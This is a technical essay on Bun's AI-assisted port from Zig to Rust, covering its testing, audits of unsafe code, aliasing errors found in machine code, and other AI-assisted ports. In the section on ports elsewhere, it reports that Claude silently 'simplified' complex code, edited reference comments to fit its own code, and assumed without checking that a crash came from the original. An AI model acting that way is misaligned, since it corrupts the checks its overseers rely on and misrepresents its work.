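Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner's case for merging a million lines of unreviewed code rests on the test suite. But Sumner left Zig because of a long list of bugs that the same suite had missed. Kelley asks, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" Both men have a stake in the argument, since Bun was the best-known program written in Zig and its company used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation.

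A test of a feature that worked in Zig will fail if the port breaks that feature, even though the suite missed old bugs elsewhere. But the old bugs survived in behaviour that no test covered, and a porting error there would survive too. Many of the old bugs needed an unusual order of events, such as a callback that closes a connection while Bun is still writing to it. A port from Zig's pointers to Rust's references is also most likely to go wrong in these situations. The 19 regressions confirm that the suite had gaps. Nineteen is a small number for a million lines of new code, but it includes only the faults that someone had noticed before the port's first stable release.

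In addition to running the tests, Sumner had two agents review every change. He checked that they were catching real differences from the Zig code and enforcing the guide and the table, and he read a lot of the code side by side with the original. Kelley's word "unreviewed" is therefore too strong, but one person cannot read a million lines in 11 days, so only agents can have read most of the code. michaellady notes that no human reviewer approved the change on GitHub before the merge.

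Kelley also argues that projects in any language get rid of bugs by spending engineering time on them. After the port, Bun's team added fuzzing for its parsers, better leak detection and repeated security reviews. It could have done all of this for the Zig version, so it is hard to say how much of Bun's later improvement is due to Rust. Sumner gives one example that favours Rust. Every call to `Bun.build()` in the last Zig version leaked about 3 MB. The team never merged an earlier attempt to fix this in Zig because, without Rust's automatic clean-up, it could not be confident that the code freed everything correctly. After 2,000 builds in one process, the Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB.

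Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team was fuzzing Bun before the port. Sumner writes that it was already fuzzing Bun's runtime functions around the clock with a tool called Fuzzilli. Kelley says the whole team had told Zig's developers in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Their published accounts don't settle this.

Kelley objects to the performance claims too. Sumner credits a speed-up of 2% to 5% to optimisation across the boundary between Rust and C++, and Kelley replies that Zig has supported this kind of optimisation for as long as Bun has existed. Bun's program file also got smaller, and Sumner's own numbers partly support Kelley on this point. On Linux the file had shrunk by about 18 MB by July, of which the port itself removed 6.8 MB. The rest came from work on the linker and bundled data, which didn't depend on the language.

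### Release 1.4 and what users found

When Sumner merged the port, he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release the port. For the next three months it was available only as a pre-release build, which a few large users adopted. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the port on 17 June. Its median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed" otherwise. This is useful evidence because frequent crashes would soon show up in a widely used program, but it covers only the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

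The database company Prisma launched a hosting service on the pre-release build. With the earlier Bun, Prisma had memory leaks and a database connection pool that did not recover after a virtual machine was paused. The port handled both problems in Prisma's tests.

Other users were less happy. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with 7 July. Lockwood counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July. By mid-August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests from all accounts. Each one needs checking before it is merged, but a long queue doesn't show that the port is faulty.

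Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the stable release on 20 August in *Bun 1.4*. The notes list more than 2,900 fixed issues, but this includes everything since version 1.3.0, and most of the releases in between were still in Zig. On 8 July, Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, which is a better measure of the port's effect. These fixes are intended differences, so anyone comparing the two versions to find errors in the port has to set them aside first.

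The same is true of changes that the team made to follow Node.js, the most widely used JavaScript runtime, or to make Bun stricter. In November, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese blog post about moving two projects to the new version, listed four things that broke. The author ran the same code on 1.3.14 and 1.4.4:

| Code | Bun 1.3.14 | Bun 1.4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| `res.writeHeader()` in a web server | Works | Error, because the function no longer exists |
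| `read()` on a paused stream | Returns everything waiting | Returns one chunk |
| `CString`, for text from a C library | An object that includes the pointer | A plain string without the pointer |
| A string without quotes in `bunfig.toml` | Accepted | Syntax error |

None of these looks like an error in the port. Bun removed `writeHeader` because version 1.4 follows Node.js 26, which no longer has it, and Bun's release notes mention the stricter reading of configuration files. To users, though, an intended change looks much like a porting error, because code that worked before the upgrade stops working. The second row is the riskiest of the four because a program that reads only once gets part of its data and no error message.

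Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks, moved to Bun 1.4.4 in October. In 20 runs on each version, memory use per container fell by 41% and cold starts were 18% faster. Part of the memory saving may come from removing Node.js, which the old containers also ran. Allam also warns users about an open regression in Bun's HTTP/2 client, which affects some Google Cloud libraries. It could be a porting error, but the compatibility table that Jarred and colleagues published marks the HTTP/2 module as rewritten for 1.4, so the regression may come from the new module instead.

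Bun's team now has a better way to tell the two kinds of fault apart. According to the 1.4 release notes, a Claude Code session continuously generates inputs and compares the new Bun's output with that of 1.3.14 and Node.js. This is differential testing with two oracles. If the new output differs from both, the difference probably comes from a porting error. If it matches Node.js and differs only from the old Bun, the change is probably a fix.

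The team took a similar approach to its next port. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced `bun check`, a port of Microsoft's TypeScript type checker. It passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests, but Sumner writes that for a program this complex "conformance tests aren't enough". So the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects to produce large numbers of errors, and compared the output with that of Microsoft's checker. The outputs counted as identical only if every error had the same file, line, column and error code.

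## Code audits of the Bun port: unsafe blocks, unsound functions and aliasing errors

Someone has to examine the Bun port's code to find out whether it follows Rust's memory rules, because comparing its output with the Zig version's can't show this. Bun's team did so twice in May 2026. Before the merge, it searched the port's optimised machine code for aliasing errors, and a week after the merge it published a classification of all the unsafe code. Between these two audits, an outsider showed in a public GitHub issue that safe code in the port could read freed memory.

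### How much of the port is unsafe

Bun's AI-generated audit counts 13,365 unsafe blocks, based on a single text search of the source code. It sorts them into 15 patterns and concludes that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe.

Two thirds of the blocks have one of three causes:

- **Performance.** Unsafe code can skip a check or manage memory by hand.
- **The Zig original.** The port copied many pointer patterns from it, and most of these could become safe code.
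- **Other languages.** Bun runs JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, an engine written in C++, and about a fifth of Bun's own code is C++ too. Most of the unsafe code at this boundary would stay, behind a wrapper.

A block counts as removable only if, after the change, safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour in a release build. An assertion that runs only in debug builds doesn't meet this test, and neither does a wrapper that merely hides the unsafe code, such as the function `hits` in the section on static and run-time checks.

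The figure of 9,300 is an estimate of work the team had not yet done. Two classifiers independently read the code at each site in the four largest patterns, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. The numbers for the other 11 patterns are rougher. The audit sets out eight clean-up steps. Repairing the safe functions that are wrong today comes first and would not change the count.

Other counts of the same port give different numbers:

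| Source | Date of the code | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| michaellady | 14 May | 10,394 | Unsafe blocks |
| michaellady | 14 May | 1,077 | Functions marked `unsafe` |
| Bun | 21 May | 13,365 | Every `unsafe` that the search found |
| Sumner | 8 July | about 13,000 | Every `unsafe` keyword |

michaellady's two figures add up to 11,471. The rest of the gap probably comes from other uses of the keyword, such as unsafe traits, and from a week of changes to the code. Sumner adds that about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines are inside unsafe blocks, and that 78% of the blocks are a single line. That is a small share, but it doesn't measure the risk, as the example of `hits` showed.

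The porting guide helps explain the high count. Under the guide, "unsafe is fine when the Zig was already unsafe", and agents had to put a comment on each block explaining why it was safe in Zig. The rule is loose because Zig has no keyword that marks unsafe code, so agents had to judge for themselves what counted. A comment based on the Zig code would also leave out Rust's extra condition, that nothing else uses the memory while a mutable reference to it is in use.

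### PathString: safe code that reads freed memory

Bun has a type called `PathString`, which packs the address and the length of a piece of text into one machine word. Here is a simplified version that keeps the two numbers separate:

```rust
pub struct PathString { addr: usize, len: usize }

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(s: &[u8]) -> PathString {
        PathString { addr: s.as_ptr() as usize, len: s.len() }
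    }
    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(self.addr as *const u8, self.len) }
    }
}
```

`init` stores the address as a plain number, so the compiler loses track of whose bytes they are. `slice` turns the number back into a reference. Its signature promises that the bytes will exist for as long as the `PathString` does, but nothing makes that true. The following code contains no unsafe block, and it compiles:

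```rust
let bytes: Box<[u8]> = Box::new(*b"hello");
let path = PathString::init(&bytes);
drop(bytes);                      // frees the text
println!("{:?}", path.slice());   // reads it anyway
```

This follows the example in the public issue, as described in Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, an AI-written summary. The issue is number 30719 in Bun's GitHub repository, according to Hacker News' *Bun Rust rewrite*, a discussion thread that opened soon after the merge. The example is a demonstration and does not show that Bun itself ever frees a path too early. The Zig version also required the programmer to keep the bytes alive. The port kept that requirement but gave the function a signature that implies there is none.

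A proposed fix, pull request 30728, marks the function as unsafe, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short article about the issue. Callers would then have to use an unsafe block and make sure that the bytes outlive the `PathString`, which the compiler would not check. A commenter on Hacker News dismissed this as an AI-produced "fix" and wanted the type to have a lifetime, which would tell the compiler that a `PathString` may not outlive its text. The compiler would then reject the line `drop(bytes)` above.

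That is the better repair, but it is more work because any structure that stores a `PathString` would need a lifetime too. For the first stage of translation, the porting guide had told agents not to give lifetimes to structures that hold text, which may be why `PathString` had none.

### Is this "undefined behaviour in safe Rust"?

The issue was titled "codebase fails basic miri checks, allows for UB in safe rust" (UB is undefined behaviour). Programmers on Hacker News argued about both claims.

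One commenter on Hacker News objected that undefined behaviour in safe Rust would normally mean a compiler fault that affects programs with no unsafe code. Here the cause is an unsafe block inside `PathString`. Others replied that callers of `PathString` write only safe code and still get undefined behaviour, which is what makes a function unsound. Both sides agree on the facts, and "an unsound function in Bun" describes the problem without suggesting a fault in Rust.

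The claim about Miri is weaker than it sounds, because Miri reports the fault in `PathString` only if a test frees the bytes and then reads them, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. The same commenter found that the port does fail Miri on an existing test, for a reason unrelated to `PathString`. The test makes pointers from one mutable reference and then creates a second mutable reference to the same object, which invalidates the pointers. The code under test did not seem to be in use anywhere.

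The commenters also disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that functions with the wrong safety label were normal in the first stage of a port, as long as the team corrected them before a release. Others would have marked nearly everything unsafe at first and removed the marks one by one after checking. The second approach makes a port look worse at first, but a reviewer can see from the marks what nobody has checked yet. In Bun's port, a function without the mark might be sound, or an agent might have left the mark off.

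### The search for broken aliasing promises

`PathString` breaks a guarantee about how long memory lives, and a larger group of errors broke the guarantee that a mutable reference is the only way to reach its data. Bun's team documented the larger group in `NOALIAS_HUNT_REPORT.md`, one of the documents that it deleted before the merge and that michaellady republished. The account below comes from that report, and michaellady's own checks of the merged code are separate evidence.

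The report calls the errors "miscompiles", a word that usually means a bug in the compiler. Here the compiler worked correctly but relied on guarantees in the Rust code that were false.

The search began with one bug. The team noticed that the compiler had kept an old reference count in a processor register while JavaScript code ran, although that code could change the count. It then looked for similar places in three stages:

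1. A pattern search found 277 candidates.
2. Two reviewers tried to find reasons to reject each candidate, and 73 survived.
3. The team read the release machine code for x86-64 processors at the 73 sites. At 23 of them, the program reused a stale value after a call that could have changed it. At 46, the code broke the aliasing rules, but the compiler happened to read the value again. The other 4 were in Windows code for which the team had no build to examine.

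The second mutable reference usually came from the code that connects JavaScript objects to Rust ones:

1. JavaScript calls a method on an object. The connecting code turns a stored raw pointer into a mutable reference and passes it to the Rust method.
2. The method calls a JavaScript callback.
3. The callback calls another method on the same object, and the connecting code makes a second mutable reference from the same raw pointer.
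4. The second method changes the object and returns. The first method continues with values that it read before the callback.

In Zig, both methods receive ordinary pointers, so the first method reads the new values. The porting guide required agents to turn pointer parameters into references and to use raw pointers in signatures only at the boundary with C. As a result, every method that had changed its object through a pointer now required exclusive access to that object. The section on theory describes the same problem in a single function, `store_both`.

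### A reference count that ends in a use-after-free

Three of the 23 sites are in `NodeHTTPResponse`, the object behind a response in Bun's Node-compatible web server. It counts its owners and frees itself when the count reaches zero. One of its methods runs when a request times out. Simplified, it looks like this:

```rust
fn on_timeout(&mut self) {
    self.ref_();        // add 1 to the count
    run_callback();     // run JavaScript
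    self.deref();       // subtract 1, and free the object at 0
}
```

The method adds itself as an owner so that the object can't disappear while the JavaScript runs. The compiler, however, may assume that only `self` can reach the object during the call, and the method does not pass `self` to the callback. It follows that the callback can't change the count. Adding 1 and then subtracting 1 leaves the original number, so the compiler saves that number and writes it back at the end:

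```
mov  r12d, [rdi+136]    ; save the count in register r12
lea  ecx, [r12+1]
mov  [rdi+136], ecx     ; store the count plus 1
call run_callback
mov  [rbx+136], r12d    ; write the saved count back
test r12d, r12d
je   free_object        ; free the object if the saved count is 0
```

Suppose that the object has one owner at the start, and that the callback adds another, for example because it begins an operation that will need the response later:

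| Step | Count in memory | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| The method saves the count | 1 | 1 |
| The method adds itself | 2 | 2 |
| The callback adds an owner | 3 | 3 |
| The method writes the saved count back | **1** | 2 |
| One of the two owners finishes | 0, so the object is freed | 1 |
| The other owner uses the object | reads freed memory | 1 |

The program goes wrong at the fourth step but may crash much later, in code unrelated to timeouts. If Bun has already reused the memory for something else, the result may be wrong data instead of a crash.

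The server can also leak memory if the original owner lets go of the object during the callback. The count then drops from 2 to 1, and the method should reduce it to 0 and free the object. Instead it writes 1 back, so the object is never freed.

The count already had the type `Cell<u32>`, which lets data change while several references point to it. This did not help, because the mutable reference to the whole object covers every field.

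### A loop that never ends

`wait_for` keeps Bun running until some condition becomes true. Simplified:

```rust
fn wait_for(&mut self, done: &mut bool) {
    while !*done {
        self.tick();    // handle events and run their callbacks
    }
}
```

One of the events is supposed to set `done` to true. But `done` is a mutable reference, and `wait_for` doesn't pass it to `tick`. As far as the compiler can tell, nothing inside the loop can change it, so one read is enough:

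```
cmp  byte ptr [rsi], 0   ; read the condition once
je   again
ret
again:
call tick
call auto_tick
jmp  again               ; no check here
```

The function returns if the condition is true at the start. Otherwise it never returns, even after an event sets the condition. A debug build would read `done` on every iteration and work as intended. `PathString`'s fault requires a mistake by the caller, so it may never have affected a user, but this fault would hang every caller that has to wait.

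### The other sites

The report sorts the 23 sites into eight groups.

| Part of Bun | Sites | Stale value | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-compatible HTTP responses | 3 | Reference count | Use of freed memory, or a leak |
| Event loop | 3 | Nesting counter; list of waiting tasks | Wrong counter; lost tasks |
| TLS encryption | 4 | Status flags; address of the TLS session | Use of a freed session; a second "closed" notice |
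| Windows named pipes | 2 | Status flags | Bun forgets that the pipe is closed and skips the clean-up |
| Pipe writing | 3 | "Done" flag; file handle | Use of a closed handle or freed memory |
| PostgreSQL client | 1 | Address and length of the request queue | Reads the old queue after it has moved |
| Response streaming | 1 | Number of bytes written | Wrong starting point for the next flush |
| Miscellaneous, including `wait_for` | 6 | Various | Endless loop, use of freed memory, lost changes |

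Not all of the aliasing errors lead to crashes. The event loop takes the list of tasks that JavaScript has scheduled with `setImmediate`, leaving the list empty, then runs the tasks and checks whether they have scheduled more. The compiler removed this check because it assumed that no other code could add to the list, and so treated it as still empty. On the ordinary path, where no task throws an exception, Bun would silently drop tasks that other tasks had scheduled.

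In several places the programmers had expected the problem. A comment in the pipe-writing code notes that a callback can change the flag `is_done`, and the next line checks the flag again, but the compiler deleted that second check. When the team compiled a small copy of this function with an experimental setting that stops Rust from marking mutable references as `noalias`, the compiler kept the check. This is good evidence that the aliasing promise caused the deletion.

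The 46 sites without a current effect are safe only by luck. In some, a pointer to part of the object reaches a nearby call, so the compiler can't rule out that the call changes the object. In others, the later read is inside a separate function that the compiler did not merge into its caller. A new compiler version or an unrelated edit could alter either condition. The count of 23 is a lower limit because the search covered only places that matched its patterns in x86-64 code, while Bun also runs on ARM.

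### Three ways to repair a site

The report recommends a different repair for each kind of site. For the timeout method, the options look like this:

```rust
fn on_timeout(&self)                          // shared reference
fn on_timeout(this: *mut Self)                // raw pointer
let this = black_box(ptr::from_mut(self));    // barrier
```

**Shared references with interior mutability.** The method takes `&self`, and the fields that change go into types such as `Cell`, which allow changes through a shared reference. Rust doesn't mark a shared reference to such an object as `noalias`, so the compiled code has to read the fields again after a callback. Changing the parameter of `wait_for` to `&Cell<bool>` fixes that function in the same way. Bun's class for child processes already worked this way, and its compiled code read the fields correctly.

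**Raw-pointer receivers.** Like the Zig original, a method that takes `*mut Self` does not require exclusive access to its object. However, every use of a field needs unsafe code, and in Bun's audit these methods are one of the two largest patterns of unsafe code. Some of their unsafe blocks therefore probably prevent aliasing errors, and an agent that replaced the raw pointers with mutable references to reduce the number of blocks could bring the errors back.

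One workaround is a one-line barrier that passes the object's address to `black_box`, a library function that the compiler treats as though it could do anything with its argument. The compiler can then no longer assume that a callback cannot reach the object. But the method still holds a mutable reference while the callback uses another, so the program still has undefined behaviour, and only the optimisation that exposed it is gone. The report calls this a stopgap.

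The report also recommends fixing the cause in the generator that produces the code connecting JavaScript and Rust, where one change could give hundreds of methods shared references. It suggests adding a lint against methods that take `&mut self` and call JavaScript, and using a compiler setting to turn off the `noalias` marks in the affected crates until the repairs are finished. The team guessed that this setting would slow Bun by less than 1% but did not measure the effect.

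### What the merged code contained

michaellady searched the merged code for these repairs. The generator now gives methods that JavaScript calls a shared reference by default. A class can opt out, and at least one, `ResumableSink`, did. michaellady had first written that the team never made this change, and corrected that after reading the generator's code.

michaellady concludes that 22 of the 23 individual sites had a fix. The published check discusses nine of those 22 individually, including the three in `NodeHTTPResponse` and `wait_for`, but not the other 13. It is also unclear how many of the 46 sites without a current effect the new generator covers, because it only changes methods that JavaScript calls directly.

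The site without a fix was `handle_reading`, which processes incoming encrypted data. After each callback, the function checks whether the connection has closed. According to the team's report, the compiler had removed that check in three places, and the function could also overwrite status flags that a callback had just changed. Three related functions in the same file got a barrier, but `handle_reading` did not, and it kept its mutable reference. The generator could not fix `handle_reading` because JavaScript doesn't call it directly.

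michaellady established this by reading the source and did not examine new machine code. The broken promise was certainly still there, and the compiler very likely still acted on it. The last check was on 16 May 2026, three months before the stable release, so the team may have repaired the function since.

michaellady also infers that the test suite was no protection against this kind of error, because it took disassembly to find the 23 sites. That is plausible, because a wrong reference count may not show until long after the test has ended.

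### Miri after the merge

Bun's team added Miri only after the merge. The command `bun run rust:miri` runs the tests of selected Rust-only crates, according to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB*, a third-party summary of changes to Bun's code. The same change fixed a serious aliasing error in `HiveArray`, a pool of reusable memory slots, and altered several other data structures so that they pass under Miri. Sumner reported that by 8 July, Miri ran on "a growing chunk" of the code in Bun's automatic tests.

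The Miri tests cover different code from the search for aliasing errors, because Miri can't run JavaScriptCore and most of the 23 sites need a callback from JavaScript or a C library. Restricting Miri to crates without such code is unavoidable, but it leaves out the places where the team had found the most serious errors.

The team runs Miri with Tree Borrows because it suits the way Bun's code uses pointers, so some of the code would probably fail under Stacked Borrows. In June, the team's list of open work still included "Stacked-Borrows provenance hardening", which means making pointers follow the stricter rules about where they come from.

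Another fix from around that time corrected a different kind of mistake. When a program read a file as UTF-16 text, Bun took a list of single bytes and relabelled it as a list of two-byte units. When Rust frees a block of memory, it has to pass the block's size and alignment to the memory allocator, and for the relabelled list it passed the wrong alignment. This is undefined behaviour, even though the program could still receive the correct text. Bun now copies the bytes into a new list.

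### Known problems in the comments

In Sumner's *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), merged on 5 June, agents reviewed 2,327 of the to-do markers left over from the port. About 1,240 were out of date, and around 495 led to a correction in the code or to a check that had been postponed. The team left 101 in place because the changes were too risky to make in bulk. Some of these markers concern values that JavaScript's garbage collector might free while Rust still uses them, or memory shared by several threads.

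One marker described a use-after-free in the package manager. A background task that saves package data borrowed its settings from the main program. According to a comment, the Zig code was written on the assumption that the settings would outlive the task. An automated reviewer flagged this as critical on 16 May, and the June change fixed it.

The same reviewer objected to a queue in the June change. The queue hands out references to all of its slots, including those not yet filled. In Rust, a reference to an uninitialised value can be undefined behaviour even if the program never reads the value. The agents had already noted in a code comment that some of the types Bun stores in the queue don't allow this, but they left the code as it was.

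### Lint settings

Neither Sumner's article nor michaellady's analysis gives the port's lint levels, so readers can't tell from them whether checks such as `static_mut_refs` or `mut_from_ref` are on. After the merge, the team made all of the port's crates inherit one shared set of lint settings. Sumner's *Clean up Zig-port phase comments and trivial lint warnings* (2026) removed several warnings, including one about an unnecessary unsafe block, and reported that the compiler's check was then clean for the code it touched, but that result means little without the lint levels.

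## Other AI-assisted ports in real projects

Bun's agents never ran the old and new programs on the same inputs before the merge. The port's most serious errors involved callbacks and shared memory. Several other projects have used AI to port code under different conditions.

### Compilers that must produce identical output

Ladybird is an independent web browser written mostly in C++. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, moved the front end of its JavaScript engine to Rust. The front end turns JavaScript source code into bytecode, the compact instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling (2026) explains in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that he started with the front end because it is fairly self-contained and has extensive tests. He decided what to port and in what order, and steered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The work took two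 weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version, so the port copies even the C++ version's register assignments, although others might work just as well. The bytecode matched on all 52,898 tests in test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. This is stronger evidence than passing the tests, because a test checks only the result of the code it runs, whereas comparing bytecode also covers branches that the test never takes.

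Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script. According to Ladybird (2026), users could turn on this comparison or switch back to C++. In March, Ladybird deleted the old C++ front end, about 20,000 lines. This ended the live comparison just before the edits that could most easily change behaviour, since Kling had planned to make the Rust more natural once the C++ was gone. The developers could still compare against bytecode from an earlier build until they changed the bytecode format on purpose. Kling reports no regressions, but his account dates from the month of the port and gives no figure for unsafe code.

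Meta's React Compiler rewrites user interface code so that it skips unnecessary work. InfoQ's *Meta Ports React Compiler to Rust for Faster Builds* (2026) reports that LLMs did the mechanical part of moving the compiler from TypeScript to Rust, while people handled the architecture and review. All 1,725 test programs passed, and the compiler's intermediate states matched the original's almost byte for byte. BestHub's *React Compiler Rewritten in Rust* concluded from these checks that the migration carried little risk.

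The team behind Oxc, a collection of Rust tools for JavaScript, then tried to use the port. Oxc's *React Compiler Support* (2026) describes it as unfinished and buggy, with output that did not yet match the original's. Meta's team had also called the port experimental. The Oxc team completed missing parts, fixed bugs, and compared their version with the original on more than 100,000 files from over 100 repositories until both produced the same output for every file. They also found bugs in the original that they want to fix, so future versions may deliberately differ from it.

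Developers of Rolldown, a bundler, withdrew their integration of the Rust compiler. According to InfoQ, the maintainer Boshen said they wanted to "de-slopify" it first. Size was also a problem, since Oxc's first integration added more than 5 MiB to the program file. By August, the build tool Vite offered Oxc's repaired version as an experimental option.

A conformance suite can miss differences between type checkers. tsz, a TypeScript type checker that its developers wrote in Rust with AI assistance, passes all 12,585 of the type-checking tests it runs. Its developers still warn that its error messages and inferred types may differ from those of Microsoft's checker, and recommend it only for experiments. For `bun check`, the port of Microsoft's Go version that comes with Bun, the extra comparison on misconfigured projects covers some of what a conformance suite can miss. A correctly configured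 project may produce no errors in either checker, which leaves little to compare. One misconfigured project, Anthropic's TypeScript library, produced 596 errors, and Sumner reports that all of them matched. His announcement is mostly about speed and testing, and gives little information about how closely people directed the work.

### Comparing battles and command-line output

Christopher Chedeau, who blogs as vjeux, had never written Rust when he ported Pokémon Showdown, a JavaScript simulator of Pokémon battles. He first asked Claude to translate it line by line. Claude produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it had "simplified" anything complicated and defined the same data structure differently in two files. Chedeau then used a script to copy each JavaScript method into the Rust code as a comment, because Claude made mistakes when copying. Claude sometimes edited these reference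 comments to fit its own code.

Given the same random seed and player choices, both versions should reach the same state at every turn of a battle. For three weeks Claude ran battles in both versions and fixed about one difference every 20 minutes, with no help from Chedeau. The project took four weeks and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The two versions still disagreed on 80 of the first 2.4 million battles, or one in 30,000. They will probably disagree more often on new battles, because Claude used these ones to repair the port.

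The simulator's objects refer to one another, which Rust's borrow checker makes difficult. Claude's workarounds included copying objects and replacing references with positions in a list. The React Compiler's port also uses positions. Positions aren't subject to Rust's aliasing rules, though they can still refer to the wrong object. Copying is riskier, because later changes to the copy don't reach the original.

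Anthropic's Mike Krieger ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript, producing 165,000 lines over a weekend. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. He treated any change in behaviour as a bug. Once all seven passed, Claude wrote further tests and ran them for four nights, and found small faults the scenarios had missed. Seven scenarios are very few for a program of that size. However, both languages manage memory automatically, so this port could not have had aliasing errors like Bun's.

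### A garbage collector in Rust

The OCaml runtime, the C program that manages memory for programs written in the OCaml language and executes their bytecode, is a much harder case. In *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, the programmer mbacarella describes porting all of it with a single Claude agent in about seven days. The port has about 40,000 lines. Although mbacarella decided the order of the work, they reviewed little of the code.

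Each of the 71 C files had a build switch that selected either the C version or the Rust version. After porting each file, the agent ran the full test suite and saved a working state. If an obscure program crashes later, a developer can go back through these states to find the file whose port caused the crash. Bun's team could not do this because it ported everything at once.

The tests found several errors. Claude sometimes swapped two numbers when it copied a table, or started a numbered list of constants at the wrong value. In one case it hit a crash and kept porting because it assumed, without running the C version, that the C version crashed too.

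The finished port passes OCaml's unmodified test suite. It can also compile the OCaml compiler, use the result to compile the compiler again, and get an identical copy. This exercises the garbage collector heavily, but both copies are built on the Rust runtime, so a mistake that affects them equally would not show up. A stronger check would compare them with a copy built on the C runtime.

A text search of the port finds 2,015 lines that contain `unsafe`. This count isn't directly comparable to Bun's 13,365 `unsafe` blocks, because one unsafe function can contain any number of pointer operations. mbacarella calls the port "probably slightly unsafer than the C". Any compatible version would need much of this unsafe code, because the runtime moves live objects in memory and exchanges raw pointers with C code. The port also kept C's raw pointers, which avoided many of the aliasing promises that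 caused trouble in Bun.

One feature could still cause undefined behaviour. The C runtime handles some errors by jumping back to an earlier point in the program, so a function can return a second time. Rust has no safe equivalent, so Claude wrote a version in assembly language. It is correct only if the surrounding code doesn't rely on certain local variables after the jump. Claude checked the two places that use it and concluded that they don't. A later compiler could arrange those variables differently, so the tests are worth repeating after each compiler upgrade. The listed tests include a data race detector but not Miri.

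The next table sets these ports beside Bun's.

| Port | Did the team compare old and new directly? | What had to match | Pointers and shared state | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird front end, C++ to Rust | Yes, until March | Every byte of bytecode | Few callbacks | None reported |
| React Compiler, TypeScript to Rust | Yes | Intermediate states and compiled code | Positions in lists | Bugs and missing parts, found by Oxc |
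| Pokémon Showdown, JavaScript to Rust | Yes | Battle state at each turn | Objects that refer to each other | 80 in 2.4 million battles |
| Anthropic's tool, Python to TypeScript | Yes | Results of seven scenarios | Automatic memory management | Small faults, found overnight |
| OCaml runtime, C to Rust | Mainly through shared tests | Expected test results | Garbage collector, threads, manual memory | None reported after the tests passed |
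| Bun, Zig to Rust | Not before the merge | Expected test results | JavaScript callbacks, manual memory | 19 regressions and 23 aliasing errors in machine code |

The ports with the most precise comparisons are mostly compilers, which turn one text into another and need few callbacks. The two ports that manage memory by hand relied mainly on test suites, so it is hard to say how many of Bun's errors a direct comparison would have prevented. Such a comparison would probably have caught the coloured package names, but the aliasing errors appeared only when a particular callback ran at a particular moment.

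Bun is also the only one of the six whose machine code is known to have been searched for aliasing errors, so the lack of reported errors in the OCaml runtime is weak evidence that it has none.

### How often people make such mistakes

People also introduce errors when they port code by hand. The best-documented case is uutils, a Rust rewrite of the GNU core utilities, standard commands such as `cp` and `chmod`. Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, made uutils the default in version 25.10. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* (2026) reports that the security firm Zellic audited uutils in two rounds and found 113 issues. The first round found 73, of which 7 were critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low, according to the audit summary quoted in Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026). The uutils developers fixed most of the 113, but Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the GNU versions of `cp`,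 `mv` and `rm`.

Forty-four of the issues received CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for security flaws. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, describes them and shows that three remained in an up-to-date Ubuntu 26.04. One is in `mkfifo`, which creates a special file through which programs exchange data:

1. The user asks for a file that only its owner may read.
2. The Rust version creates the file with permissions that let everyone read and write it.
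3. It then looks the file up again by name and restricts its permissions.

Between the second and third steps, an attacker can replace the file with a link to another file, and the command then changes the other file's permissions. The GNU version creates the file with the right permissions from the start. Both versions end in the same state when nobody interferes, so the Rust version would pass a differential test that checked only the final file. At least eight of the 44 flaws are races of this kind.

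Other flaws are simpler. `chmod` reported success if it changed the last file, even if it had failed on earlier ones. `comm`, which compares two files, replaced any bytes that were not valid UTF-8, and `sort` crashed on file names with such bytes. Hassnain found crashes with the same cause in ACTOR's translations. In *44 CVEs in uutils*, Endler points out that experienced developers wrote this code and that neither the borrow checker nor Clippy's lints caught any of the flaws.

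These figures don't give an error rate to compare with AI ports. First, uutils is a rewrite, not a translation. A commenter on the news site LWN (2025) blamed one of its bugs on the project's decision not to derive its code from the GNU source, whose licence would then apply. A faithful line-by-line port of `mkfifo` would have set the right permissions when it created the file, as the GNU version does. Second, Zellic spent months looking for security flaws, whereas Kling's "zero regressions" comes from test suites and his own browsing, so the two numbers partly depend on how hard people looked.

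Microsoft's move of the TypeScript compiler to Go is a closer match, because its developers did translate the existing code. Anders Hejlsberg, the project's lead, told Microsoft's developer site that only a port could preserve the exact behaviour that users depend on, and that a rewrite from scratch would have produced different errors. The team also tried Rust, but Hejlsberg says it "just wasn't feasible", partly because the old code relies on garbage collection. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Progress on TypeScript 7* (2025) listed 74 test cases that still differed, all from unfinished work or intended changes. This is similar to the results reported for the better AI ports, but it is also the developers' own account and covers only known tests.

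### Which ports become public

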